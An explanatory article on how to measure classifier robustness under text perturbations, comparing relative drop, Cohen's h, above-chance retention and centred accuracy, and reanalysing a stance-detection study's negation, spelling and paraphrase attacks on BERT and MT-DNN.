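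Health statisticians know this problem well, because they can count either the people who have an illness or the people who don't. *Race and Mortality Revisited* points out that the absolute difference between two groups is the same for the good outcome and the bad one, but the relative difference is not. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* used data from 92 countries to compare regional inequality in the share of children with three doses of a common vaccine and in the share with no doses. Inequality was generally greater for the three-dose share in absolute terms and for the no-dose share in relative terms. Part of the reason is that any difference looks large when divided by a small number.

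Zhu and colleagues' argument about different metrics is stronger. Dividing by the clean score cancels the units, so it doesn't matter whether a score runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. But losing a tenth of a BLEU score may still be easier or harder than losing a tenth of an accuracy score. The division also measures performance from zero, even though guessing usually scores well above zero in classification.

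Dividing by the clean score does not make robustness independent of that score. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detection in noisy images, divides the perturbed score by the clean score (p ÷ c), which gives one minus the relative drop, and describes the result as independent of absolute performance. But if every model lost 10 points, one that started at 90% would keep 89% of its score and one that started at 40% would keep 75%. The paper reports that this measure rises linearly with accuracy, and some of that relationship could come from the formula alone.

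Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, were wary of using the same scores to measure both performance and robustness, so they relied mainly on consistency. They ran nine open-weight models on six datasets, testing each item with 24 combinations of prompt wording and settings. Performance still explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, and the models were more consistent than their accuracy alone would predict. Strong performance and robustness therefore seem to go together, but a correlation between clean scores and relative drops is poor evidence that they do.

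### Asymmetry and undefined values

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to the PDR in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. They studied ordinary variation in wording, such as typos, changes of case and paraphrases, which can raise a score as well as lower it.

The asymmetry objection to PDR is that a gain and a loss of the same size get very different values. A rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has a PDR of −700%, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a PDR of 87.5%. A score that cannot go below zero can lose at most 100% of its value, but a gain from a low starting score can be far more than 100%. An average PDR can therefore depend mostly on a few large gains. Suppose nine classifiers each lose 20% of their score and a tenth rises from 5% to 50%. The tenth has a PDR of −900%, so the average is −72%, although nine of the ten classifiers got worse.

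Something similar may explain a strange result in *PromptRobust*. Zhu and colleagues tested the model Vicuna on altered instructions they had crafted against another model, T5. For one attack, the average PDR was −1.39, or −139%, with a standard deviation of 5.67. No PDR can be higher than 1, so some of the relative gains behind this average must have been very large.

Small gains in accuracy under attack are also common, and they make the PDR negative. When Hu and colleagues replaced a random word in each case with a common synonym, LLaMA3's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 68.8%, a PDR of −1.3%. Some definitions don't allow for negative values. For example, *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) uses the PDR formula under the name Robustness Degradation Index and gives its range as 0 to 1.

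The other objection is that the PDR is undefined when the clean score is zero, because the formula divides by that score. This almost never happens with a whole dataset, since even a poor classifier gets some items right, but it happens often with single items. Ackerman and colleagues calculate a separate PDR for each original question and its variants, and the score on the original question is either 1 or 0. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, their seven models answered only 13% to 39% of the original questions correctly. When a model gets the original question wrong, the PDR is undefined if the model answers even one variant correctly.

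Leaving out the undefined values biases the average PDR. The invented classifier above went from 80 to 72 correct answers out of 100, with 12 right answers turning wrong and 4 wrong answers turning right. Its PDR on the whole dataset is 10%. When PDR is calculated for each item, it is 100% for the 12 new mistakes and undefined for the 4 corrected answers. The remaining 84 items count as 0%, including those that were wrong both times, for which Ackerman and colleagues set the value at zero. The average over the 96 items with a defined value is 12.5%, because it excludes the 4 corrected answers.

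Ackerman and colleagues cite *PromptRobust* as an example of work that leaves out undefined items. But its formula adds up the scores over the whole dataset before dividing, so a wrong answer on one item does not make the PDR undefined. The objection is a good reason to avoid averaging PDRs item by item, but a weak one against using the PDR of a dataset. When answers are marked right or wrong, the asymmetry objection applies to groups of items rather than single ones. A single original question can never score 0.1 under such marking, so a PDR of −700% can arise only for a group of items or with a metric that gives partial credit.

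Item-level PDRs are still in use. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues include one as an additional measure, but their printed formula divides the original score by the altered one, rather than the reverse. As printed, it gives a PDR of 100% for an item that went from wrong to right and is undefined for one that went from right to wrong. This is probably a misprint, but readers who reuse the formula will get meaningless results.

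### Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h instead, an established measure of the difference between two proportions. With the scores written as proportions between 0 and 1, and angles in radians:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p) − 2 × arcsin(√c)

A negative h means the score fell. For CH, the attacked score gives 1.619 and the clean score 2.065, so h is −0.45. For CBOW, the values are 1.444 and 1.844, so h is −0.40. CH is therefore slightly less robust than CBOW by this measure, as it is by the absolute drop. The two measures rank all six systems in the negation test in the same order.

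This agreement is expected because, between about 30% and 70%, h is roughly twice the absolute drop written as a proportion. It departs from the absolute drop near 0% and 100%, where the formula stretches differences. Ackerman and colleagues compare a fall from 100% to 80% with a fall from 80% to 60%. Both are 20 points, but h is more than twice as large for the first. A classifier that started at 80% would have to fall to about 36% to have the same h as the first fall. The relative drop is larger for the second fall, at 25% compared with 20% for the first.

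The stretching is meant to make equal values of h about equally detectable in samples of the same size. Scores close to 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample, so a given difference there is easier to distinguish from chance. Users may care more about how much damage an attack does than about how detectable the drop is.

Cohen's h answers both objections to the PDR. It is defined for every pair of scores, including zero, and reversing a change only reverses its sign. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −1.57, and the opposite rise gives 1.57. Unlike the relative drop, it also has the same size whether one counts correct answers or errors.

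The main weakness of h is that it has no everyday meaning. An h of −0.45 doesn't show how many answers changed, so readers tend to rely on conventional labels, in which 0.2 to 0.5 is "small" and 0.5 to 0.8 is "medium". By these labels CH's loss is small, although it went from nearly three correct answers in four to barely one in two. Jacob Cohen, the statistician who popularised the measure, advised researchers to prefer standards based on experience in their own field. Another limitation is that the justification for h applies to proportions such as accuracy, but not to macro F1. Ackerman and colleagues suggest other measures for scores that are not simply right or wrong.

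For single items with one altered copy each, h adds very little. Ackerman and colleagues divide h by π so that it ranges from −1 to 1. An answer that turns wrong then counts as −1, one that turns right as 1 and all others as 0. In the invented test, the average is (4 − 12) ÷ 100, or −0.08, which is the absolute drop of 8 points with a minus sign. Ackerman and colleagues use several variants per item, so their averages can differ from the absolute drop, but often not by much. For example, Llama3-Instruct fell from 0.37 to 0.33 on PopQA, and its average normalised h was −0.04.

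### How "a 10% drop" is misread

A phrase like "a 10% drop" becomes more ambiguous as the clean score falls. From a clean score of 80%, an absolute drop leaves 70% and a relative drop leaves 72%. From 30%, they leave 20% and 27%. For a clean score of c%, the two results differ by 10 − c/10 percentage points.

Eurostat's *Glossary:Percentage change* (2021) defines a percentage change as the later number divided by the earlier one, minus 1, times 100, and lists the percentage point as a separate concept. By this definition, a "10% drop" from 80% always means a fall to 72%. Many writers don't follow this convention. *Writing about health inequality* calls the mix-up between percentages and percentage points a common point of confusion in health reports, and it occurs in robustness papers too. For example, *Too Big to Fool* describes the fall from 80% to 75% as a "5% Accuracy Drop" just before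 giving its relative drop as 6.25%.

Naik and colleagues write that accuracy on the negation test decreased by 23.4% on average. This figure must be in percentage points, because their published scores show an average loss of 23.3 points over the six systems. The average relative drop is 33%. The systems' clean scores average 70.5%, so a reader who took 23.4% as a relative drop would expect an average attacked score of about 54%, but the actual average is 47%. That reader might also conclude that these systems are more robust than a classifier with a published PDR of 30%, although their relative drop is larger.

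### Choosing a measure and printing the scores

The absolute drop is the most useful measure for predicting how a classifier will perform in practice. If a share s of incoming texts contains the alteration, expected accuracy is c − s × (absolute drop), provided that the texts otherwise resemble the test set. In the negation test, the system with the highest clean score started half a point above CH but lost 34.7 points, while CH lost 21.3. That system would be the better choice only if fewer than about 4% of texts contained the added phrase. CH scores higher than CBOW both with and without the attack, so it is the better choice at any share, even though CBOW loses fewer points.

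The relative drop suits comparisons across tasks with different metrics or very different clean scores, where a one-point drop can mean different things. The rise in errors suits a classifier that is nearly always right and whose mistakes have serious consequences. If a filter's accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, its relative drop is about 1%, but the staff who deal with its mistakes have twice as much work. Cohen's h is helpful when accuracies are close to 0% or 100%, or when gains and losses need equal weight.

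Medical researchers face the same choice when they report a treatment's effect. The guideline *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for outcomes that either happen or don't. Relative effects tend to be more consistent across groups with different baseline risks, but on their own they can exaggerate a benefit when the outcome is rare. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of published trials report both.

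For classifiers, it is simpler to report the clean and attacked scores beside whichever measure the paper uses. Readers can calculate all four measures from those two scores, but they cannot recover the scores from a relative drop alone. A PDR of 10% could be a fall from 90% to 81% or from 40% to 36%, and only the first classifier may be worth using. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), which tests a way of making language models more robust, uses the PDR for Zhu and colleagues' reasons, alongside clean and attacked accuracy.

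Printing the scores also lets readers catch mistakes. For one model's accuracy on paraphrased requests, Qiang and colleagues report a clean score of 82.78%, an attacked score of 80.21% and a PDR of 8.62%. Those two scores give a PDR of 3.1%. A clean score of 87.78% would give 8.62%, so the most likely explanation is one wrong digit in the clean score.

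## Should a drop be counted from zero or from the score of guessing?

The relative drop divides the points a classifier loses under attack by its whole clean score, part of which it could get by guessing. With three equally common labels, random guessing gets about 33% of the items right. A classifier that starts at 90% and loses all its skill still scores about 33%, so its relative drop is only 63%. For the drop to be larger, the classifier would have to do worse than guessing.

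A complete loss of skill can cause a relative drop of at most 1 − chance ÷ c, where chance is the score of guessing and c is the clean score. For a clean score of 90%, this maximum is 44% with two labels, 63% with three and 72% with four.

Counting a drop from zero can be misleading, as two results in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) show. Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model, scored 69.3% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best of four endings to a passage. Mistral-7B, another small model, also scored 69.3%, but on PIQA, which has only two options per question. A spelling attack lowered Gemma to 46.9% and Mistral to 54.1%. These are relative drops of 32% and 22%, so Gemma seems less robust. But Gemma is still 22 points above chance, while Mistral is only 4 points above it.

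### Above-chance retention

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure how much of the score above chance survives:

R = 100 × (p − chance) ÷ (c − chance)

An R of 100% means no loss, and an R of 0% means that the classifier scores no better than guessing. In the example above, Gemma's R is 49% and Mistral's is 21%, so Gemma is more robust by this measure, even though its relative drop is larger.

The idea is close to Cohen's kappa, an older measure that Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, writes as (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). When the labels are equally common, R is the kappa under attack as a percentage of the kappa on clean text. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies the same correction to rates of agreement because its tests have different chance levels, such as 1/5 and 1/4.

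Counting from the score of guessing makes the losses in the negation test by Naik and colleagues look much larger. NB and InferSent are both sentence encoders, and NB has the highest clean score of all the systems.

| System | Clean score | Attacked score | Relative drop | Above-chance retention (R) | Above-chance loss (100 − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NB | 74.2% | 39.5% | 47% | 15% | 85% |
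| CH | 73.7% | 52.4% | 29% | 47% | 53% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 46.8% | 33% | 36% | 64% |
| CBOW | 63.5% | 43.7% | 31% | 34% | 66% |

NB lost just under half of its score, but about 85% of its score above chance. The above-chance loss equals the relative drop multiplied by c ÷ (c − chance), where c is the clean score. This multiplier is 1.8 for NB and 2.1 for CBOW, because a larger share of CBOW's clean score could have come from guessing.

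Because the multiplier is larger for weak classifiers, counting from chance can change a ranking. InferSent has a larger relative drop than CBOW but a smaller above-chance loss. In the earlier comparison, CH had a smaller relative drop than CBOW as long as it lost less than 1.16 times as many points. For above-chance loss, that limit rises to 1.34, the ratio of their clean scores above chance. In close cases, above-chance loss therefore favours the classifier with the higher clean score even more than the relative drop does.

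### When the clean score is close to chance

R is unreliable for a classifier that was originally barely better than guessing, because c − chance is then very small. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned several encoders on RTE, an NLI dataset with two labels, and tested them after removing or shuffling words. These changes remove information, but R is calculated the same way.

| Encoder | Alteration | Clean score | Score after alteration | Relative drop | R |
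|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Nouns removed | 58.7% | 48.9% | 17% | −13% |
| XLM-R | Words shuffled | 59.2% | 54.1% | 9% | 45% |
| XLM-R | Verbs removed | 59.2% | 59.5% | −1% | 103% |

XLM-R started only 9.2 points above chance. The RTE development set has 277 items, so one extra correct answer in a single run adds 0.36 points to accuracy but about 4 points to R. The same extra answer would add less than 1 point to R for a classifier that starts at 90% on a two-label dataset of the same size.

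The definition of chance also matters more here. Random guessing gets 50% on RTE, but always giving the more common label gets 52.7%. Raising the chance level from 50% to 52.7% lowers XLM-R's R after shuffling from 45% to about 21%, although its answers are the same.

A negative R can come from luck or from a consistent mistake. ModernBERT's 48.9% is so close to 50% that the difference could easily be luck, but a score far below chance is a sign of the second. In a separate test, Naik and colleagues paired sentences with copies in which they had replaced one word with its antonym, and labelled every pair a contradiction. CBOW got only 6.3% right, against 33% for guessing. The systems they tested tended to answer "entailment" because the two sentences shared nearly all their words.

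It therefore makes sense to check that the clean score is really above chance before calculating R. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) does this by calculating how often random guessing would match or beat a given score. On 277 two-label items, one run of guessing scores at least 54.1% about 9% of the time. The paper also shows that a classifier chosen as the best of several needs a higher baseline, because the best of several random guessers usually scores above 50%. The best of ten averages about 54.6% on 277 items. If a clean score does not clearly beat the appropriate baseline, it is better to report the two scores and the chance level without R.

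A model can score above chance even without the text. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (2024) garbles the passage for each multiple-choice question and points out that scores usually stay above 1/k, where k is the number of options, because the model may already know the answer or be able to work it out from the question. Researchers could instead count from the score without the passage, but this can make the denominator very small even for a strong model.

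Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested GPT-4o on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, after removing everything except nouns and verbs from the supplied evidence. GPT-4o kept 92% of its performance when measured from chance, but only 23% when measured from its score without evidence (95% confidence interval −14% to 50%). The second estimate is imprecise because the intact evidence had raised the score by only five points.

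### Macro F1 has no single chance level

When k labels are equally common, a program that ignores the text has an expected accuracy of 1/k however it chooses its answers, but its macro F1 depends on how it guesses. If a label belongs to a share r of the items and the program assigns it at random to a share q of all items, its precision on that label is r, its recall is q, and its F1 is 2rq ÷ (r + q).

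If the program gives each label as often as it really occurs, then q = r and the F1 for that label is also r. *MoVa* (2025), a study of classifying moral values in text, uses this result to set its random baseline. The labels' shares add up to 1, so the average F1 over k labels is 1/k, which Opitz shows is the highest expected macro F1 that guessing can achieve.

For arc, the four-label stance dataset dominated by "unrelated" items, there are at least three reasonable chance levels:

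- choosing each label equally often: 0.19
- always answering "unrelated": 0.21
- giving each label at its true frequency: 0.25

The first two are the baselines that Schiller and colleagues report, and the third follows from the formula. Always giving the most common label scores higher than random guessing on three of their ten datasets. Each of those three has four labels, one of which covers more than 70% of the items. Random guessing scores higher on the other seven, and its average over all ten is 0.36, against 0.29 for always giving the most common label.

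The choice of baseline can change R a lot. On perspectrum, a fairly balanced two-label stance dataset, the two baselines are about 0.50 and 0.35. If a hypothetical classifier's score fell from 0.60 to 0.55 on this dataset, its R would be 50% with the first baseline and 80% with the second.

Anyone reporting R for macro F1 should therefore give the chance level, the guessing method behind it and the label frequencies. The most cautious choice of chance level is 1/k, since a higher chance level gives a lower R whenever the score has fallen. Macro recall, the average of recall over all labels, avoids this choice because every way of guessing scores 1/k. For example, a program that always gives one label has a recall of 1 on that label and 0 on the others, which averages to 1/k.

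Papers should also state their formula for macro F1. Opitz notes that some use the name for a different calculation, which averages precision and recall over the labels before combining them. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz examined 42 overview papers for classification competitions, and only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric.

### Answer bias

Even with a suitable chance level, a fall in accuracy can exaggerate how much of its ability to tell classes apart a model has lost. A language model used as a classifier scores every possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. If an alteration raises the score of "neutral" on every item, many answers will switch to "neutral". The model may still give higher "neutral" scores to the items that are neutral than to the others, but accuracy doesn't reflect this.

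Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3, an early large language model, labelled too many film reviews positive with one prompt. The usual rule is to answer "positive" when the model gives that label a probability above 50%. Raising the threshold to 68% brought accuracy to 94%, so the model could separate the reviews well and only the cut-off was wrong.

Newer models have similar biases on unaltered text. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found a strong general preference for "entailment" on two NLI datasets. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B never answered "contradiction". Correcting for this bias raised its accuracy on MultiNLI from 49.2% to 59.1%.

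Altering the text can make a model's answer bias much stronger. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from RTE, the share of items to which Qwen3.8-27B gave its most frequent answer rose from 51% to 90%. The two OLMo 3 models shifted much less. For OLMo 3 32B on MultiNLI, the share rose only from 38% to 44%. Differences in raw accuracy therefore reflect both lost information and answer bias.

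### Centred accuracy

Centred accuracy removes a constant preference for any answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate it separately for the clean set and for each altered set:

1. Record the model's score for every possible answer on every item.
2. Average the scores for each answer over all items in the set.
3. Subtract that average from the answer's score on each item.
4. Take the answer with the highest remaining score, and calculate accuracy as usual.

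In this invented example, the model answers "yes" to all four items before centring:

| Correct answer | Score for yes | Score for no | Centred yes | Centred no | Answer after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Yes |
| Yes | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| No | 6 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| No | 5 | 4 | −1.5 | 1.5 | No |

The average score is 6.5 for "yes" and 2.5 for "no". Subtracting these averages raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, because the scores already ranked the items correctly. Only the final accuracy calculation requires the correct answers.

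DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the strongest answer bias of the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested. On MultiNLI without nouns, its above-chance retention was 22% from raw accuracy and 49% from centred accuracy, so centring reduces its apparent loss from 78% to 51%. This test deleted words, so the figures don't show how much answer bias contributes to drops under negation, spelling or paraphrase attacks.

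Adding words can also shift answers, as the extra wrong "neutral" answers on the negation set suggested. On the similar set with "and true is true", Naik and colleagues found that wrong "neutral" answers made up 84.7% of CH's errors, compared with 32.9% on the clean set. These counts show a shift, but we would need CH's scores to tell whether they still separated the neutral items from the rest.

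Subtracting averages is an established correction. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to improve a model's answers and explains it as moving the boundary between labels. Zhao and colleagues had earlier estimated the bias by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A". Zhou and colleagues found that this can backfire when the task compares two texts, because two "N/A" inputs match and the model leans towards "entailment". Averaging over the real items avoids this.

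The averages should come from the dataset being tested. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused corrections from one dataset on another, only 22% of the transfers kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. For transfers between models or between prompts, 10% did.

Centring can also do harm when some labels are much more common than others. On arc, a good classifier should give "unrelated" a high average score, because that answer is right for three quarters of the items. Subtracting the average would push the classifier towards the rarer labels. Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this by calculating the averages on a sample with equal numbers of each label. About 100 items were generally enough, but they have to be labelled.

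Some hosted models do not return answer scores, which makes centring impossible, but researchers can still report how often the model gave each label before and after the attack. Where scores are available, both raw and centred accuracy are worth reporting. Centred accuracy is a better guide to how much information the model can still use, but raw accuracy reflects the answers people get when they use the model without centring.

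## What did the test on ten stance detection datasets find?

Schiller and colleagues ran negation, spelling and paraphrase attacks on two classifiers across ten stance detection datasets. The classifier with the higher clean score lost more of that score under all three attacks. The preprint dates from January 2020 and the journal version from March 2021, so the results describe BERT-era encoders rather than current language models. The journal version gives the clean and attacked scores behind its summary measures, so readers can recalculate them. Some of these measures don't mean what their names suggest.

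### The datasets and the two classifiers

The ten datasets come from five kinds of source and vary greatly in size and balance:

| Dataset | Source | Labels | Training items | Test items | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arc | Debating forums | 4 | 12,382 | 3,559 | Unrelated (75%) |
| argmin | Web search | 2 | 6,845 | 2,726 | Against (56%) |
| fnc1 | News | 4 | 42,476 | 25,413 | Unrelated (73%) |
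| iac1 | Debating forums | 3 | 4,227 | 924 | For (56%) |
| ibmcs | Encyclopedia | 2 | 935 | 1,355 | For (55%) |
| perspectrum | Debating forums | 2 | 6,978 | 2,773 | For (52%) |
| scd | Debating forums | 2 | 3,251 | 964 | For (60%) |
| semeval2016t6 | Social media | 3 | 2,497 | 1,249 | Against (51%) |
| semeval2019t7 | Social media | 4 | 5,217 | 1,827 | Comment (72%) |
| snopes | News | 2 | 14,416 | 3,154 | For (74%) |

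The task also varies across the datasets. In fnc1, the classifier compares a headline with a news article, while in semeval2016t6 it reads a tweet about a named topic such as feminism or atheism. Two datasets, scd and semeval2019t7, have no explicit topic, so the classifier has to infer it from the text. In argmin, iac1 and scd, the test items are about topics absent from the training items.

The simpler of the two classifiers is BERT, which Schiller and colleagues trained separately on each dataset, producing ten models. The other is MT-DNN, a version of BERT that its developers had already trained on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes NLI. Schiller's team trained it further on all ten stance datasets at once, about 99,000 items in total. The datasets shared one encoder, but each had its own output layer because their labels differ.

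MT-DNN therefore had two advantages over BERT, the GLUE tasks and the joint training. The researchers also tested each advantage alone. BERT's average macro F1 on the clean test sets was 0.618. GLUE alone raised it to 0.652, joint training alone to 0.659, and the two together to 0.670. The attack experiments covered only BERT and MT-DNN, so the results can't show directly which advantage made MT-DNN lose more performance under attack.

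The researchers trained every model five times with different random seeds and averaged the scores, because results vary from seed to seed. The overall score is the unweighted average of the ten macro F1 scores, so ibmcs counts as much as fnc1 despite having far fewer items.

### The three attack sets

The attacks altered every item in every test set. For the negation attack, Schiller and colleagues adapted the tautology from the NLI test by Naik and colleagues. They moved it from the end of each sentence to the beginning, as "false is not true and", because their classifiers read only the first 100 words or word pieces of an input, so a phrase at the end of a long post would often have been cut off. In long texts, the added phrase pushes some of the original words past this limit, so the attack also removes a little content.

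The spelling attack makes two errors in each part of an item. It swaps two letters in one word and, in another, replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, choosing only words of at least four letters. An item with a topic and a comment therefore gets four errors. The perspectrum item about longer school days becomes "School Day Sohuld Be Ectended" and "So much esaier for oarents!", and the predicted label changes from support to undermine. The attack is heavier than the one in the NLI test, which makes a single error per hypothesis.

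For the paraphrase attack, the researchers translated the texts into German and back, using two models they trained themselves. Some of the paraphrases are poor. For example, "She doesn't want to have to wear what everyone else is wearing" became "It does not want to carry what all others bear".

Sofi, Fortier and Cocarascu (2022), in *A Robustness Evaluation Framework for Argument Mining*, object that these attacks ignore the relation between a comment and its topic. One of their own tests replaces the topic, for example by pairing an argument about abortion with the topic "minimum wage". A good classifier should then no longer label the sentence as an argument on the given topic. None of the three attacks on the stance datasets would show whether a classifier ignores the topic.

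### Three correctness ratios from three methods

Schiller and colleagues estimated a correctness ratio for each attack, meaning the share of items altered as intended. They took 25 items from each dataset, 250 in total, but used a different method for each attack:

| Attack | Correctness ratio | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1.0 | Assumed |
| Spelling | 0.584 | Readability formula |
| Paraphrase | 0.484 | Two human annotators |

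The researchers assumed a value for the negation ratio because adding a tautology to a text leaves its meaning and grammar intact. This is reasonable, but nobody checked it on the stance texts.

The spelling ratio comes from the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

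The researchers counted an altered item as incorrect if its grade was higher than the original's. But a misspelling doesn't normally change the number of words or sentences, so the grade can rise only if the program counts more syllables. A program that counts groups of vowels would find one syllable in "should" and two in "sohuld". That would raise the grade of the five-word topic "School Day Should Be Extended" by 2.4 years, and the item would count as incorrect even though readers can easily tell what the word should be. The ratio of 0.584 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the labels are still right.

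A later study shows how arbitrary this check is. Rajendran and Trabelsi (2023), in *Exploration of Contrastive Learning Strategies toward more Robust Stance Detection*, made the same two kinds of spelling error and also used the Flesch–Kincaid formula. They concluded that every item had been altered correctly, a ratio of 1.0.

One author and an outside researcher judged whether each paraphrase meant the same as the original text. On average, they accepted 48.4% of the paraphrases. Their kappa was 0.47, usually called moderate agreement, and ranged from 0.34 on arc to 0.56 on argmin.

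The annotators' question was also stricter than a stance label requires, because a paraphrase passed only if every sentence kept its meaning. A long post against school uniforms could fail over one garbled sentence and still be plainly against them. The share of paraphrases with a correct label is therefore probably higher than 48.4%, but the study does not measure it.

### The average results

These are the macro F1 scores averaged over the ten datasets. One point is 0.01.

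| Test set | BERT score | BERT absolute drop (points) | BERT relative drop | MT-DNN score | MT-DNN absolute drop (points) | MT-DNN relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6181 | – | – | 0.6695 | – | – |
| Spelling | 0.5568 | 6.1 | 9.9% | 0.5767 | 9.3 | 13.9% |
| Negation | 0.5914 | 2.7 | 4.3% | 0.5871 | 8.2 | 12.3% |
| Paraphrase | 0.6012 | 1.7 | 2.8% | 0.6380 | 3.2 | 4.7% |

MT-DNN loses more performance than BERT under every attack. The difference is largest for negation, where MT-DNN's relative drop is nearly three times BERT's. Schiller and colleagues had expected MT-DNN to lose less because it had been trained on far more text, including forum and social media posts in which typing errors are common. They thought this would help it handle misspellings and rewording.

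MT-DNN's score drops more than BERT's under all three attacks, whether the drops are absolute or relative. MT-DNN's clean score is 1.08 times BERT's, so the two measures would rank the models differently only if MT-DNN's absolute drop were between 1 and 1.08 times BERT's. It is 1.5 times BERT's for spelling, 3.1 times for negation and 1.9 times for paraphrase. If scores are measured as the amount above random guessing, which averages 0.363 on these datasets, the upper limit rises to 1.20, still well below all three ratios.

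Despite its larger drop, MT-DNN has a higher average score than BERT in every condition except negation. It leads by 5.1 points on clean text, 2.0 points under the spelling attack and 3.7 points under the paraphrase attack. Under negation, its average is 0.4 points below BERT's, and it scores lower on eight of the ten datasets. If macro F1 behaved like accuracy in a mixture of clean and altered texts, BERT would be the better choice on average only if more than about 92% of texts contained the added negation.

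Schiller and colleagues warn that the loss of robustness can cancel the gains from joint training, or even make the model inferior in real use. Their averages for the negation attack support the claim that the gains can be cancelled. The averages are little reason to prefer BERT for ordinary text, because people rarely write "false is not true and", the phrase used in the attack.

### Potency

To compare the attacks, the study uses two measures from research on automated fact-checking. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, introduced potency as a score for attacks and resilience as a score for the systems under attack. Their systems decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. The formula for potency is:

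potency = correctness ratio × average of (1 − attacked score) over all systems

Raw potency is potency calculated without the correctness ratio, which stops an attack from getting credit for lower scores caused by faulty items. One attack on the fact-checking systems replaced words with synonyms and then back-translated the claims. It had the highest raw potency in the study, at 65.6%, but only 34% of its claims were grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's rules, so its potency was 22.3%, the lowest.

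On the stance datasets, the spelling attack has a raw potency of 43.3%, negation 41.1% and paraphrase 38.0%. Most of this error was there before the attacks, because raw potency measures the distance from a perfect score of 1 and neither classifier was close to perfect on clean text. The clean scores average 0.644, so an attack that changed nothing would have a raw potency of 35.6%.

| Attack | Raw potency | Already present on clean text | Added by the attack (points) | Potency |
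|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 43.3% | 35.6% | 7.7 | 25.3% |
| Negation | 41.1% | 35.6% | 5.5 | 41.1% |
| Paraphrase | 38.0% | 35.6% | 2.4 | 18.4% |
| No change | 35.6% | 35.6% | 0 | 35.6% |

Between 82% and 94% of each raw potency is error that the classifiers made without any attack. After multiplying by the correctness ratio, leaving the texts unaltered would count as a more potent attack than misspelling or paraphrasing them, because unaltered texts have a correctness ratio of 1.

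Thorne and colleagues avoided this misreading by including unmodified claims in their results. These claims had a potency of 43.5% and ranked second of six, behind only hand-written rules for rewording and negating claims. Schiller and colleagues don't report this baseline, but readers can calculate it from their clean scores.

### Resilience

Resilience is a classifier's average attacked score, with each attack weighted by its correctness ratio:

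resilience = sum of (correctness ratio × attacked score) ÷ sum of correctness ratios

For BERT, this is (0.584 × 0.5568 + 1 × 0.5914 + 0.484 × 0.6012) ÷ 2.068, or 58.4%. MT-DNN gets 59.6%, so by this measure it is slightly more robust. Schiller and colleagues point out that the comparison ignores the clean scores. MT-DNN has a higher clean score than BERT and loses more points under attack, but still ends up with the higher score.

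Resilience is still useful in practice because it measures how well a system performs on altered text, and it can rank systems differently from performance on clean text. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a fact-checking competition whose organisers used resilience to score entries. The entry with the highest resilience, 37.3%, ranked seventh of eight on ordinary claims.

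The weights are a weaker part of the measure. Nobody checked the correctness of the negation attack, yet it accounts for 48% of the total on the stance datasets, compared with 28% for spelling and 23% for paraphrase. A low ratio also makes a faulty attack set count for less without removing the faulty items, so the paraphrase scores still include all the texts whose meaning had changed.

An earlier version of the measure, in Thorne and Vlachos's *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), did remove them by calculating resilience only on claims that had passed a manual check. This is better where the budget allows, because every remaining error is real. For the stance datasets, it would have meant checking nearly 44,000 test items for each attack or accepting a much smaller attack set.

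### Resilience_rel

To take the clean score into account, Schiller and colleagues created their own measure, Resilience_rel:

Resilience_rel = 1 − |sum of (correctness ratio × (clean score − attacked score)) ÷ sum of correctness ratios|

BERT scores 96.6% on this measure and MT-DNN 92.7%, which matches the order of their relative drops. The measure averages the absolute drops, weighted by the correctness ratios, and subtracts the result from 1. It doesn't divide by the clean score, so it isn't relative, despite its name. BERT therefore lost an average of 3.4 points and MT-DNN 7.3. Dividing these losses by the clean scores gives weighted relative drops of 5.5% and 11.0%, so a relative version of the measure would be 94.5% for BERT and 89.0% for MT-DNN.

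The correctness ratios have little influence on this comparison. If all three attacks counted equally, BERT would score 96.5% and MT-DNN 93.1%. The doubts about the readability formula and the annotators therefore don't change the finding that MT-DNN lost more on these attack sets.

The vertical bars in the formula make a negative result positive, so a classifier that gained 5 points under attack would get 95%, the same as one that lost 5 points. This doesn't affect the averages here, because both classifiers lost points under all three attacks.

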